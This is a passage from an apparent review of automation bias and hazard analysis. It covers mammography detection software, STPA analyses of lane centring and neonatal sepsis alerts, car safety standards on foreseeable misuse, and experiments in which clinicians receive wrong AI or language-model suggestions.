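Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the 30 cancers, including four of the nine unmarked ones, were probably undetectable on the X-ray. They based this on the answers of six experienced readers who looked at all the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Without those six cancers, unaided readers found 73% of all the cancers and 54% of the unmarked ones, and readers with the software found 33% of the unmarked ones. The misses per 100 become 27, 46 and 67, so both steps shrink a little, to 19 and 21. The apparent influence of the software is still statistically significant, but it now rests on only five cancers, so the figures may not hold for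 unmarked cancers in general.

Another weakness is that readers weren't assigned at random, because the researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software may have been less skilled. They found fewer of the correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%), though that difference could be chance. If we treat those nine points as a difference between the groups, about 16 of the 25 points remain. But the group with the software had better qualifications, with 12 radiologists out of 20 readers against six out of 19.

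The set of cases was also unrealistic. Half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening, and the software missed two-thirds of the cancers, up from about a third in the trial. Readers who had learned in the trial to expect good software may have relied on it more than its performance here justified. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

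The readers with the software also recalled fewer of the healthy women without marks, 6% compared with 12% for the unaided readers. So some of the extra missed cancers may have come from a general reluctance to recall anyone the software had not marked. In real screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, that reluctance would spare many women a needless recall. Whether this benefit is worth the missed cancers depends on how often the software leaves a cancer unmarked, which happens much less often in real screening than in this study.

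### How careful readers can still miss more

Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that such errors can't be explained as simply as they usually are, by complacency, which people are trained to avoid by staying alert. They proposed three ways in which even a conscientious reader using software can miss a cancer that she would have found alone.

*Reduced search* means that the reader stops before she has examined the whole image. She may stop because she trusts the software or because she runs out of time. Makers of such software set it to miss few cancers, so it also makes many false marks. The version in the trial placed about two on each case. The reader has to look at every mark and work out why it is there, and a reader who distrusts the software may spend longer on this than one who trusts it. Checking the marks can therefore leave her too little time to finish her search, even when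 there is a mark on the cancer.

*Explicit diagnostic misuse* means giving the software's marks more weight in a judgement than its designers intended. Alberdi and colleagues saw signs of misuse in the trial. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software moved towards "no recall" with it, but they showed no such shift for women with cancer. The researchers suspect that the lack of a mark reassured them. The misuse is "explicit" when a reader breaks the rule against dropping a recall after seeing the marks, because she could then notice the misuse.

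A *raised diagnostic threshold* is harder to notice. Suppose a clinic can manage 50 recalls for every 1,000 women, and a reader already recalls that many (the numbers are invented). The software flags ten more women who deserve a recall. To stay within the limit, she stops recalling the ten least suspicious women on her old list, reasoning that the software would probably have flagged them if anything were wrong. She may well find more cancers overall. But if one of the women she dropped has a cancer that the software missed, the reader will not recall her, even though she saw something suspicious and would have recalled her without the software.

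These readers all still care about the result, and some are using their time sensibly. Skitka's students, who followed an aid they doubted while steering with a joystick, may have been doing something similar. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators sometimes save effort for other tasks by depending on a tool they know is unreliable.

The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. A clinic could make readers record a provisional decision before they see the marks. This should help if readers have been searching less because they expect the software to find things. But it takes time, so it could make things worse for readers who are already rushed, and it may not help readers who have raised their threshold for recall. Alberdi and colleagues call the three mechanisms conjectures, and their 2004 data can't distinguish between them, since a shorter search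 and a higher threshold would both lead readers to recall fewer women of every kind.

Their results suggest that missing marks are more worrying than misplaced ones. Readers with the software did 13 points worse than unaided readers on cancers marked in the wrong place, and 25 points worse on cancers with no marks. A mark in the wrong place at least keeps the reader looking at the image. An analyst who counts both kinds of error as "missed by the software" would overlook this difference.

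### Which readers the marks helped

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data from the British trial to find out which readers the software had helped and which it had hurt. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They rated each reader by adding the proportion of cancers she recalled to the proportion of healthy women she did not recall, and subtracting one. A reader who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

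The software raised the 44 lower-scoring readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the six best readers' recall rate for the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Unaided, those six had found about 40% of the difficult cancers, against 29% for everyone else, so a drop of 14.5 points would eliminate their advantage.

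Many readers improved slightly, while a few got much worse. Across the trial's 3,000 judgements of women with cancer, the gains come to about 32 extra correct decisions and the losses to about 13 fewer. Both numbers are small enough that an average could show no effect.

Surprisingly, these results suggest that the best readers are more susceptible to bad advice. A possible reason is that the software gave them little useful help. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers, which they mostly found anyway, but only four of the 15 difficult ones, where help would have been useful.

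The finding needs to be replicated on new data before anyone relies on it. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory, and they separated good readers from others, and easy cancers from difficult ones, after seeing where the effects were. The group of best readers had only six people. Selecting them by their performance in one session and then looking at another session also risks regression to the mean, because some of them probably did well by luck. The researchers think this mattered little, because a reader's score was only weakly related to how many cancers she found. If the result holds, a hospital can't assume that its best readers are unaffected by the software's mistakes.

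### The effort of correcting an output

The effort of correcting a wrong output can also change what operators do with it, even when they have time to check it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas emissions figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested value "according to the AI", and had to say whether the value was right. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the workers only had to reject a wrong value, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

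Workers who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions, which Beck and colleagues present as people saving themselves effort. But these workers also rejected fewer right suggestions, and their raw accuracy was slightly higher overall, at 68% against 66%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the workers, accuracy was the same in both groups. The extra work made people more inclined to agree, which can still matter a great deal to a hazard analyst because accepting a wrong value and rejecting a right one seldom do equal harm.

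A single catch rate for "wrong values" would not be useful here, because some errors were much easier to catch than others. Workers caught 82% of suggestions with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. For one table, nearly four in five workers rejected a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to verify.

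Three other results count against simple remedies. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, although it was small (75 pence for the top tenth). Workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no more careful later than those whose first three were all right. Workers who had said in an earlier survey that they disliked AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions, and they may differ from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

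Beck and colleagues regret that their experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. It shows that people's errors depend on how they have to respond to an output, but without such a group it can't show whether the suggestions led people into mistakes they would not have made alone.

### Harm after a correct output

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for the loss to expect from each decision that an AI system makes or supports:

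E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

*F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *S* is the severity of the harm, *A* is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and E is the expected value. The middle term is the probability that a failure causes harm. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations neglect this term because they spend their money on making the model more accurate.

They are right to emphasize the middle term, but their formula omits harm that follows a correct output. Like Strigini and colleagues, they start their proof from a sum with two parts, one for when the system fails and one for when it does not. They then assume that harm requires a failure, which sets the second part to zero. Applied to the numbers in Strigini and colleagues' example, the formula counts only 4.8 of the 18.9 missed cancers per 100. In the other three-quarters of the misses, the software had marked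 the cancer but the reader still did not recall the woman.

Software that correctly marks a cancer still helps to cause the reader's miss if the mark sits among a dozen false ones, or if checking the marks takes up time the reader needed. Many of those misses would probably have happened without the software, and only a comparison with unaided readers could show how many. An analyst who assumes that harm requires a failure won't look for these cases.

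A second disagreement is about whether engineers can treat the terms separately. Srivastava and Sah say that an organisation can invest in reducing failures or in stopping them from causing harm, independently of each other. Strigini and colleagues expect readers to adjust when the software changes. Readers may become less attentive as it improves, for example, so lowering its failure rate could raise the chance that the remaining failures do harm. They add that readers may adjust slowly in screening, because they see so few missed cancers that they might not notice the improvement.

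Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. They assume that human reviewers catch 85% of the failures, which cuts the monthly loss from $1,275,000 under near-full automation to $225,000. If the software's recommendation influenced the reviewers so that they caught only half, the loss would be $750,000. The benefit of having reviewers depends almost entirely on the catch rate, which Srivastava and Sah made up for illustration, and they leave testing the model on real data to future work.

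Srivastava and Sah's formula fits software that acts without human approval. Their main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software placed orders by itself. No trader interpreted an output before each order went through, so assuming that the harm began with a failure introduces little error. When a person makes the decision, the analyst has to restore the term they removed and find out how operators respond to correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

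## The view that the hazard lies in the interaction

In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed softly in Moscow in a crosswind. Its pilots tried to slow it with the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. Because using reversers in flight would be dangerous, the aircraft kept them locked until switches detected weight on the wheels, and the landing was too gentle to activate the switches. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

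In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this accident to argue that a system can cause harm even when none of its components has failed. The lock worked as designed, and the pilots' decision would have been sensible if the reversers had been out. The danger came from the gap between what the aircraft was doing and what the pilots thought it was doing. Engineers who hold this view look for such gaps by studying the operator, the software and the procedures together.

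### Operators as controllers

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind this approach, which treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that acts on something to keep it in a safe state. Its *control actions* are the commands it gives, and *feedback* is the information it gets back. A controller chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call this a "mental model" when the controller is a person. Thomas writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2013) that accidents often occur when this model is wrong.

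A driver using lane centring controls a car and also supervises a program that steers it. Most of what she knows about the program comes from its displays, its sounds and the way the car moves. Similarly, a clinician's understanding of a patient may come partly from software's scores and alerts. The operator therefore has to catch the model's errors using beliefs that the model's output helped to form.

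Analysts can measure how much worse operators do after a wrong output by comparing operators with and without the software. Analysts who take the control view want to know what the operator believed at that moment and which part of the design led her to believe it.

### The steps of the analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that Leveson and Thomas built on this theory. It has four steps:

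1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. They go through every control action and work out when it would lead to a hazard. Each such case is an *unsafe control action*.
4. They write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

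The third step considers four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller does not provide it, the controller provides it, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The second kind includes actions that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. Leveson and Thomas say that these four kinds are provably complete.

Every entry has to include the context that makes the action unsafe. "The function steers left while the lane runs straight" is usable, but "The function steers left" is not, because a car on a left-hand bend should steer left. The context must be the real state of the road, and the controller's mistaken belief about it belongs in the fourth step.

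In STPA, analysts also list an unsafe action even if a safeguard would probably stop it. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method and refuse to make assumptions about how well pilots will respond. Under ISO 26262, a belief that drivers can hold the wheel lowers the required safety level, but in STPA it doesn't remove any unsafe action from the list.

### A driver with lane centring

Suppose the hazard is that the car leaves its lane. The lane-centring function and the driver both control the steering, and the driver can override the function. Each can go wrong in all four ways.

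| Kind of unsafe control action | Steering by the function | Override by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The function does not steer when the lane bends | The driver does not turn the wheel back when the car drifts out of its lane |
| Provided | The function steers towards an exit when the lane runs straight | The driver pulls against a correct command on a bend |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The function steers after the car has already crossed the line | The driver takes over after the car has already crossed the line |
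| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The function stops steering halfway round a bend | The driver lets go of the wheel before the function has resumed steering |

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) used this kind of list of unsafe actions to choose which faults to inject in simulations of openpilot, an open-source system for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. In one run, faulty radar data made the car brake for too short a time.

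A test of the function alone would leave out the driver's column. To explain why a driver might fail to turn the wheel back, an analyst starts with a belief that would make this seem reasonable, such as "the car is following its lane". Leveson and Thomas give four ways a controller can come to hold a wrong belief. The feedback may be incorrect, as when a display draws the lane in the wrong place because the software has misdetected it. The driver may receive correct feedback and misread or ignore it. The feedback may arrive late, or the design may not provide it at all. Each cause needs a different remedy, and better lane detection would help with only some of them.

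The Mountain View crash also involved a control loop in the other direction, in which the car monitored its driver ineffectively. An analyst would record that the car let the driver continue without watching the road, then ask what feedback the car had about his attention. A sensor that detects a hand on the wheel can't show where the driver is looking.

A system's failure to inform the driver can itself be listed as an unsafe control action. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) analysed a driver in an automated vehicle whose brakes malfunction during a lane change. One unsafe control action it lists is the vehicle dealing with the malfunction without telling the driver enough about it. The harm studied is stress, but too little information could also leave a driver unprepared to take over.

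### A clinician with a deterioration alert

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a sepsis alert for premature babies. Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that babies catch after their first week of life. It looks much like other conditions, and a blood culture shows it only after the disease has progressed, so doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, despite the side effects. A Dutch hospital is developing software that estimates a baby's risk and raises an alarm before anyone suspects sepsis. At the time of the analysis, the software ran in "shadow mode", so clinicians did not yet use its alarms.

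The researchers found twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the alert. Some concern the blood test, which a physician may fail to order, or may order needlessly, late or too soon. Others concern diagnosis and treatment. The software may give no alarm when the risk is high, give a false or late alarm, or give so many alarms that physicians stop responding. A physician who hears no alarm may also assume that the risk is low and wait.

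Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of the control structure. If physicians may use the alert as they see fit, they are at the top and the alert is feedback. If the hospital requires them to use it, the software is above them, because its output constrains what they do. A false alert takes only a moment to dismiss if the physician is free to do so, but if she must act on it, it can lead to a needless blood test or course of antibiotics. An analyst who studied only the software would miss this difference, because the software could be identical in both hospitals.

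### Correct outputs that mislead

Both analyses find outputs that an accuracy test would mark as correct but that still help cause harm. One reason is that the output comes too late. An alarm may correctly identify a baby with sepsis, but only after the best time for treatment has passed. A chime may correctly tell a driver to take over, but only three seconds before the lane markings end, which is probably too late if her attention has wandered. A test catches this only if its designers decided in advance how early the output has to come.

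An operator can also misread a correct output. Leveson and Thomas give an example of software making the same mistake. An aircraft's brake controller uses wheel speed to work out whether the aircraft has stopped. If the wheels lock in a skid, the sensor correctly measures a speed of zero, and the controller stops braking while the aircraft is still sliding. Similarly, Rismani and colleagues point out that a physician who doesn't understand the reason for a correct alarm could order the wrong test.

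An output may also disappear without the operator noticing. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its satellite navigation lost its signal and switched to estimating the ship's position. The officers on watch carried on as though the positions were still accurate. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback stops. On a ward, a physician may naturally take a missing alarm to mean that nothing is wrong, so a loose sensor and a healthy baby can look the same.

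Finally, good performance can make a system seem more capable than it is. After a car has stayed in its lane for an hour, its driver may conclude that it can also cope with roadworks or a stopped lorry. Every steering command may have been correct, and no single command caused the false belief, so a list of errors would not contain it.

### What the PHASE study found

Rismani and colleagues asked whether STPA, which engineers developed for machines such as aircraft, works for machine learning. Besides the sepsis alert, they analysed an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

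They concluded that the method's steps carry over and that the list of unsafe control actions needs little change. They made more substantial changes elsewhere, adding losses such as privacy and creativity and allowing a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. They also added scenarios in which a model changes after people have learned to use it. For example, a retrained alert might be more accurate overall but miss a type of case that physicians have come to rely on it to catch.

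The insulin pump is a useful comparison because no person approves its doses. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions for it, which amounted to the patient getting too much or too little insulin because a component malfunctioned or passed on bad data. In the sepsis case, many of the scenarios involved a physician who misunderstood, mistrusted or waited for the software. This supports the idea that the interaction needs its own analysis when a person makes the decision, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

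The study shows that analysts can apply the method to such systems, but it can't show that the resulting lists are complete or that the scenarios matter in practice. The lead author did the analyses, and the other researchers, outside experts and published work served as checks. Nobody compared the sepsis list with what physicians did, because they were not yet using the alert. The researchers left nurses and parents out of the clinical diagram for simplicity, although a nurse may be the first to hear an alarm. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's views and that a scheme of control and feedback represents shared decisions poorly. They suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

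### Harm without a malfunction in car standards

The car safety standard ISO 26262 originally had a definition of a hazard that covered only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour" of the system under analysis. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that this is too narrow for driver assistance, because a driver may stop monitoring the steering if she thinks the system is smarter than it is, and then fail to react when she has to.

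The standard could treat the driver's behaviour as foreseeable misuse, which it already required manufacturers to mitigate. Salay and colleagues thought this might be too simple, because automation can also erode a driver's skills and slow her response, which can cause harm even if the car never malfunctions and she never misuses it. They proposed widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and vehicles without any malfunction. They did not propose widening it to cover failures peculiar to machine learning, such as a program that finds a loophole in its reward function, because engineers can trace those to faults.

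ISO has since addressed part of this problem in a separate standard and left faults to ISO 26262. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, dealt with hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for its task or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The 2022 edition applies to automation levels 1 to 5, according to ISO, and still covers foreseeable misuse.

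The standard distinguishes two ways misuse can contribute to harm. *Direct* misuse can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, for example if a driver switches on a motorway function in a city street. *Indirect* misuse prevents the driver from controlling hazardous behaviour that has another cause. A driver who looks at his phone while the car steers towards a barrier seems to fit this description, so a manufacturer following ISO 21448 should consider him in its analysis. The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* excludes "feature abuse", meaning intentional actions that clearly violate the intended use, such as attaching a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

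The boundary is less clear for a driver who rests one hand on the wheel while playing a game. The same sensor detects his hand, but he isn't trying to fool it. Many drivers will probably do this, so excluding it as abuse would be a mistake.

ISO 21448 goes some way towards the wider definition that Salay and colleagues wanted, since it counts harm that occurs without a fault. But a driver might follow the manual, watch the road, and still become slower to take over after months of supervising. She has not misused anything, and if her unpractised reactions were the problem, it is hard to say that the function was insufficient. The wider definition would include her case. On the practical side, *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality* argues that the standard lacks concrete guidance on validating misuse scenarios.

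### Complacency and the design

The word "misuse" suggests that the driver is at fault, and so does "complacency", the usual explanation when an operator fails to notice that automation has gone wrong. The human-factors researcher Neville Moray and his colleague Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the cause may be "poor systems design". Aerossurance, an aviation-safety consultancy, quotes the passage in its article *Complacency*.

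Leveson and Thomas describe a small case that fits this view. Pilots in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals, although the same model did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly when it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to change the software, rather than blame or retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

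*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) makes a similar complaint about the official investigation of the *Royal Majesty*, which concluded that the officers had missed numerous opportunities to notice that the ship was off course. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that investigators still end up explaining failures by people's motivation, even though research shows how tools and tasks shape behaviour. Bainbridge (1983) had earlier attributed the problem to designers' expectations and to the tasks that automation leaves for people, who have to take over in the abnormal conditions that the automation can't handle.

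Moray and Inagaki's objection also rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has several instruments to watch and looks at the most reliable one once a minute. If each fault shows there for only 15 seconds, she will miss about three in four without being careless, and if she looked more often she would have to neglect something else. Designers can help her much more by making faults stay visible.

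Some evidence suggests that the person matters too. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), from the US research organisation MITRE, describes a study in which 40 students monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring the system, and the original researchers concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent. But these students were also worse at tracking a target by hand, where there was no automation to trust, so the questionnaire may partly have measured general inattentiveness.

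A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that personal, situational and automation-related factors act together. If so, Moray and Inagaki are right that "complacency" can't fully explain operators' misses, but the design doesn't always fully explain them either. An analyst can test which matters more in a given case by giving the same operators a different display. If they miss far less, the hazard should be recorded as a design hazard.

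### Long lists without a ranking

The main criticism of STPA is that it produces many scenarios without showing which matter most, so a hospital that can afford to fix only five wouldn't know which to choose. The PHASE guideline says that analysts can typically find at least two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. For the twelve unsafe control actions in the sepsis case, that makes 24 to 60 scenarios in one of the three parts of the analysis.

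One of the defenders' replies, from Leveson and Thomas, is that analysts can rank results by the losses they lead to. This helps to separate a risk of death from a risk of wasted time, but not to rank hazards within a system where most of them can kill. In the sepsis case, all three clinical hazards lead to loss of life, so ranking by that loss doesn't separate them.

Leveson and Thomas also reject calculating a failure probability for each component, arguing that software and people don't fail at random in the way such calculations assume. They have a point, since an operator's error rate can change with the software, the workload or the display. But measured rates are still useful. Alberdi and colleagues found a wider gap between readers with and without detection software when marks were missing than when they were misplaced, which is enough to put missing marks higher on a list of hazards.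 The conditional-failure formula of Strigini and colleagues can then combine such differences with how often each error occurs.

Other replies concern the amount of work. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, recommends starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for solutions at that level, and adding detail only where none turns up. For example, if a clear "monitoring off" signal deals with every way an alert can vanish, nobody needs to list all the loose cables and dead batteries. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts the scenarios into four classes by where in the control loop the problem lies. Guidance from JASA (2025), a Japanese association for embedded systems, tells analysts to wait until the fourth step to ask whether an unsafe action is realistic, though they may drop one that is plainly impossible if they record why. These measures shorten the list but do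 not rank the scenarios that remain.

Leveson and Thomas also claim that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every scenario those methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's main advocates, and the extra scenarios are an advantage only if they are real dangers.

The most direct reply is to take the ranking from outside STPA. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) found 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated car and rated the hazards for severity and exposure. Nobody in that car had to take over, so the analysts did not need to estimate what a driver would do. For a car that a driver supervises, they would, and the ratings would reintroduce the doubtful assumptions about drivers that STPA leaves out. *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse* combines STPA with simulations that estimate the probability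 of harm from misuse of automatic emergency braking. The ranking from such a simulation is only as good as its assumptions about drivers, and checking those assumptions requires observing what drivers do.

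## Do clinicians catch wrong outputs?

Researchers can test how clinicians handle wrong outputs by using old or invented cases with known answers. If clinicians are a good safeguard, they should reject most of the wrong outputs. If outputs lead clinicians into mistakes, clinicians should do worse with a wrong output than with none. If the hazard depends on how clinicians and outputs interact, the harm from similar errors should vary with the task and the display.

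The published rates at which wrong outputs mislead clinicians differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion beside the image was wrong. In another, wrong advice from AI overturned a pathologist's correct judgement in 7% of estimates.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

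In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

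| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, and experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, got more than half of those cases wrong. The inexperienced ones rated the AI at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. It is reasonable for a radiologist who believes this to defer to the AI, whereas Skitka's students followed an aid they doubted.

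The experiment compared cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, and no radiologist rated the images without a suggestion. Help from right suggestions may therefore account for some of the 80%, and the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists includes both that help and the harm from wrong suggestions. A rating in the wrong category counted as wrong even if the mistake would not have changed what happened to the woman.

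People may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from an AI. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried, according to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. If people do follow both equally, some of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to take advice, and reminding clinicians that the adviser is a machine may not help much.

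### Why a pathology study found a rate of 7%

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. A DNA test can wrongly come back negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25%, which one common sequencing method requires.

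Each participant estimated 20 images alone and, two weeks later, estimated them again with predictions from a working AI system. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but the second was on the wrong side, as was the AI's prediction. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%.

They also say that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. Participants crossed the line to the AI's side only 67 times, 38 times to the wrong side and 29 to the right one, so on this measure the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good. The average estimate still got closer to the truth. Its error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image.

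The reluctance was only partial. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44, so people moved nearly halfway towards the AI. A pathologist who had said 5% alone and then saw 35% would typically end up near 20% and stay below the threshold. One who had said 20% and then saw 40% would end up near 30% and cross it. Counting only the estimates that crossed the threshold therefore misses much of the AI's influence.

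The 7% also has a different denominator from the radiologists' error rates. Dratsch and colleagues divided by the number of cases with a wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all estimates, including those that could not count as automation bias because the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong without it.

We can make the mammogram results roughly comparable. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the 40 cases. If the radiologists would otherwise have done as well on those cases as on the rest, the inexperienced ones lost 60 points on 30% of cases, or 18 ratings in every 100, and the very experienced ones lost 11 in every 100. Both figures are above 7, but much closer to it than 80 is.

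In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer of a large language model (a program that generates text) and the sources it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

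Those 23 are only 3% of the 736 decisions. But the physician was right and the model wrong in just 48 decisions, and physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of them, or 35%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should consider the 3% alongside the 110 corrections. To work out how many wrong outputs the hospital can tolerate, an analyst needs the 35%, because it measures how often physicians gave up a right answer when the model was wrong.

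The tasks also differed in which errors counted. A pathologist could move several points towards a wrong prediction without crossing the 25% line, so many small errors were not counted. Incorrect mammogram suggestions were off by at least a whole category, so a radiologist who accepted one was always counted as wrong.

The pathologists had also judged every image before they saw the AI's prediction, and the radiologists had not. This probably explains less than it seems to, because the pathologists' two sessions were two weeks apart so that they would not repeat answers from memory. Their first estimate therefore served more as a baseline than as an answer they were committed to. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had recorded their answers only moments earlier and still gave up a third of the relevant right ones. The pathology study also had no group that estimated the images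 twice without AI. People seldom give the same percentage twice when they judge by eye, so some of the 38 crossings might have happened anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues found 19 cases of automation bias with the ten-second limit and 19 without it, although they had expected time pressure to make it more common. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With so few cases this is weak evidence, but it suggests that hurried clinicians might not defer to wrong outputs more often but might make larger errors when they do.

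### Physicians who consult a language model

The first randomised trials of language models tested whether physicians reason better with one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently made little use of the model's better answers.

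Later trials found more benefit, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians diagnosed better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that physician and model together reliably beat the model alone.

This seems to count against the idea that a clinician makes the system safer, but a written case is an unfair test of that idea. The physician has only the text the model was given, so she can't notice that the patient looks worse than the notes suggest.

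These trials also don't show what physicians do with a wrong answer, because nobody controlled when the model was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, did control this. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

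Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians given the flawed set named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The effect of each wrong recommendation was probably much larger than 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if performance on the other half did not suffer, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those physicians, they lost about 40 points on the flawed cases. This estimate is rough and has the same limitation as the mammogram experiment, since the comparison group received correct advice rather than none.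 Still, it makes it hard to argue that a short training course makes physicians a reliable safeguard.

Clinical training in the task itself may do more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents were randomly assigned one of two sets, and a case with a sound estimate in one set had a misleading one in the other.

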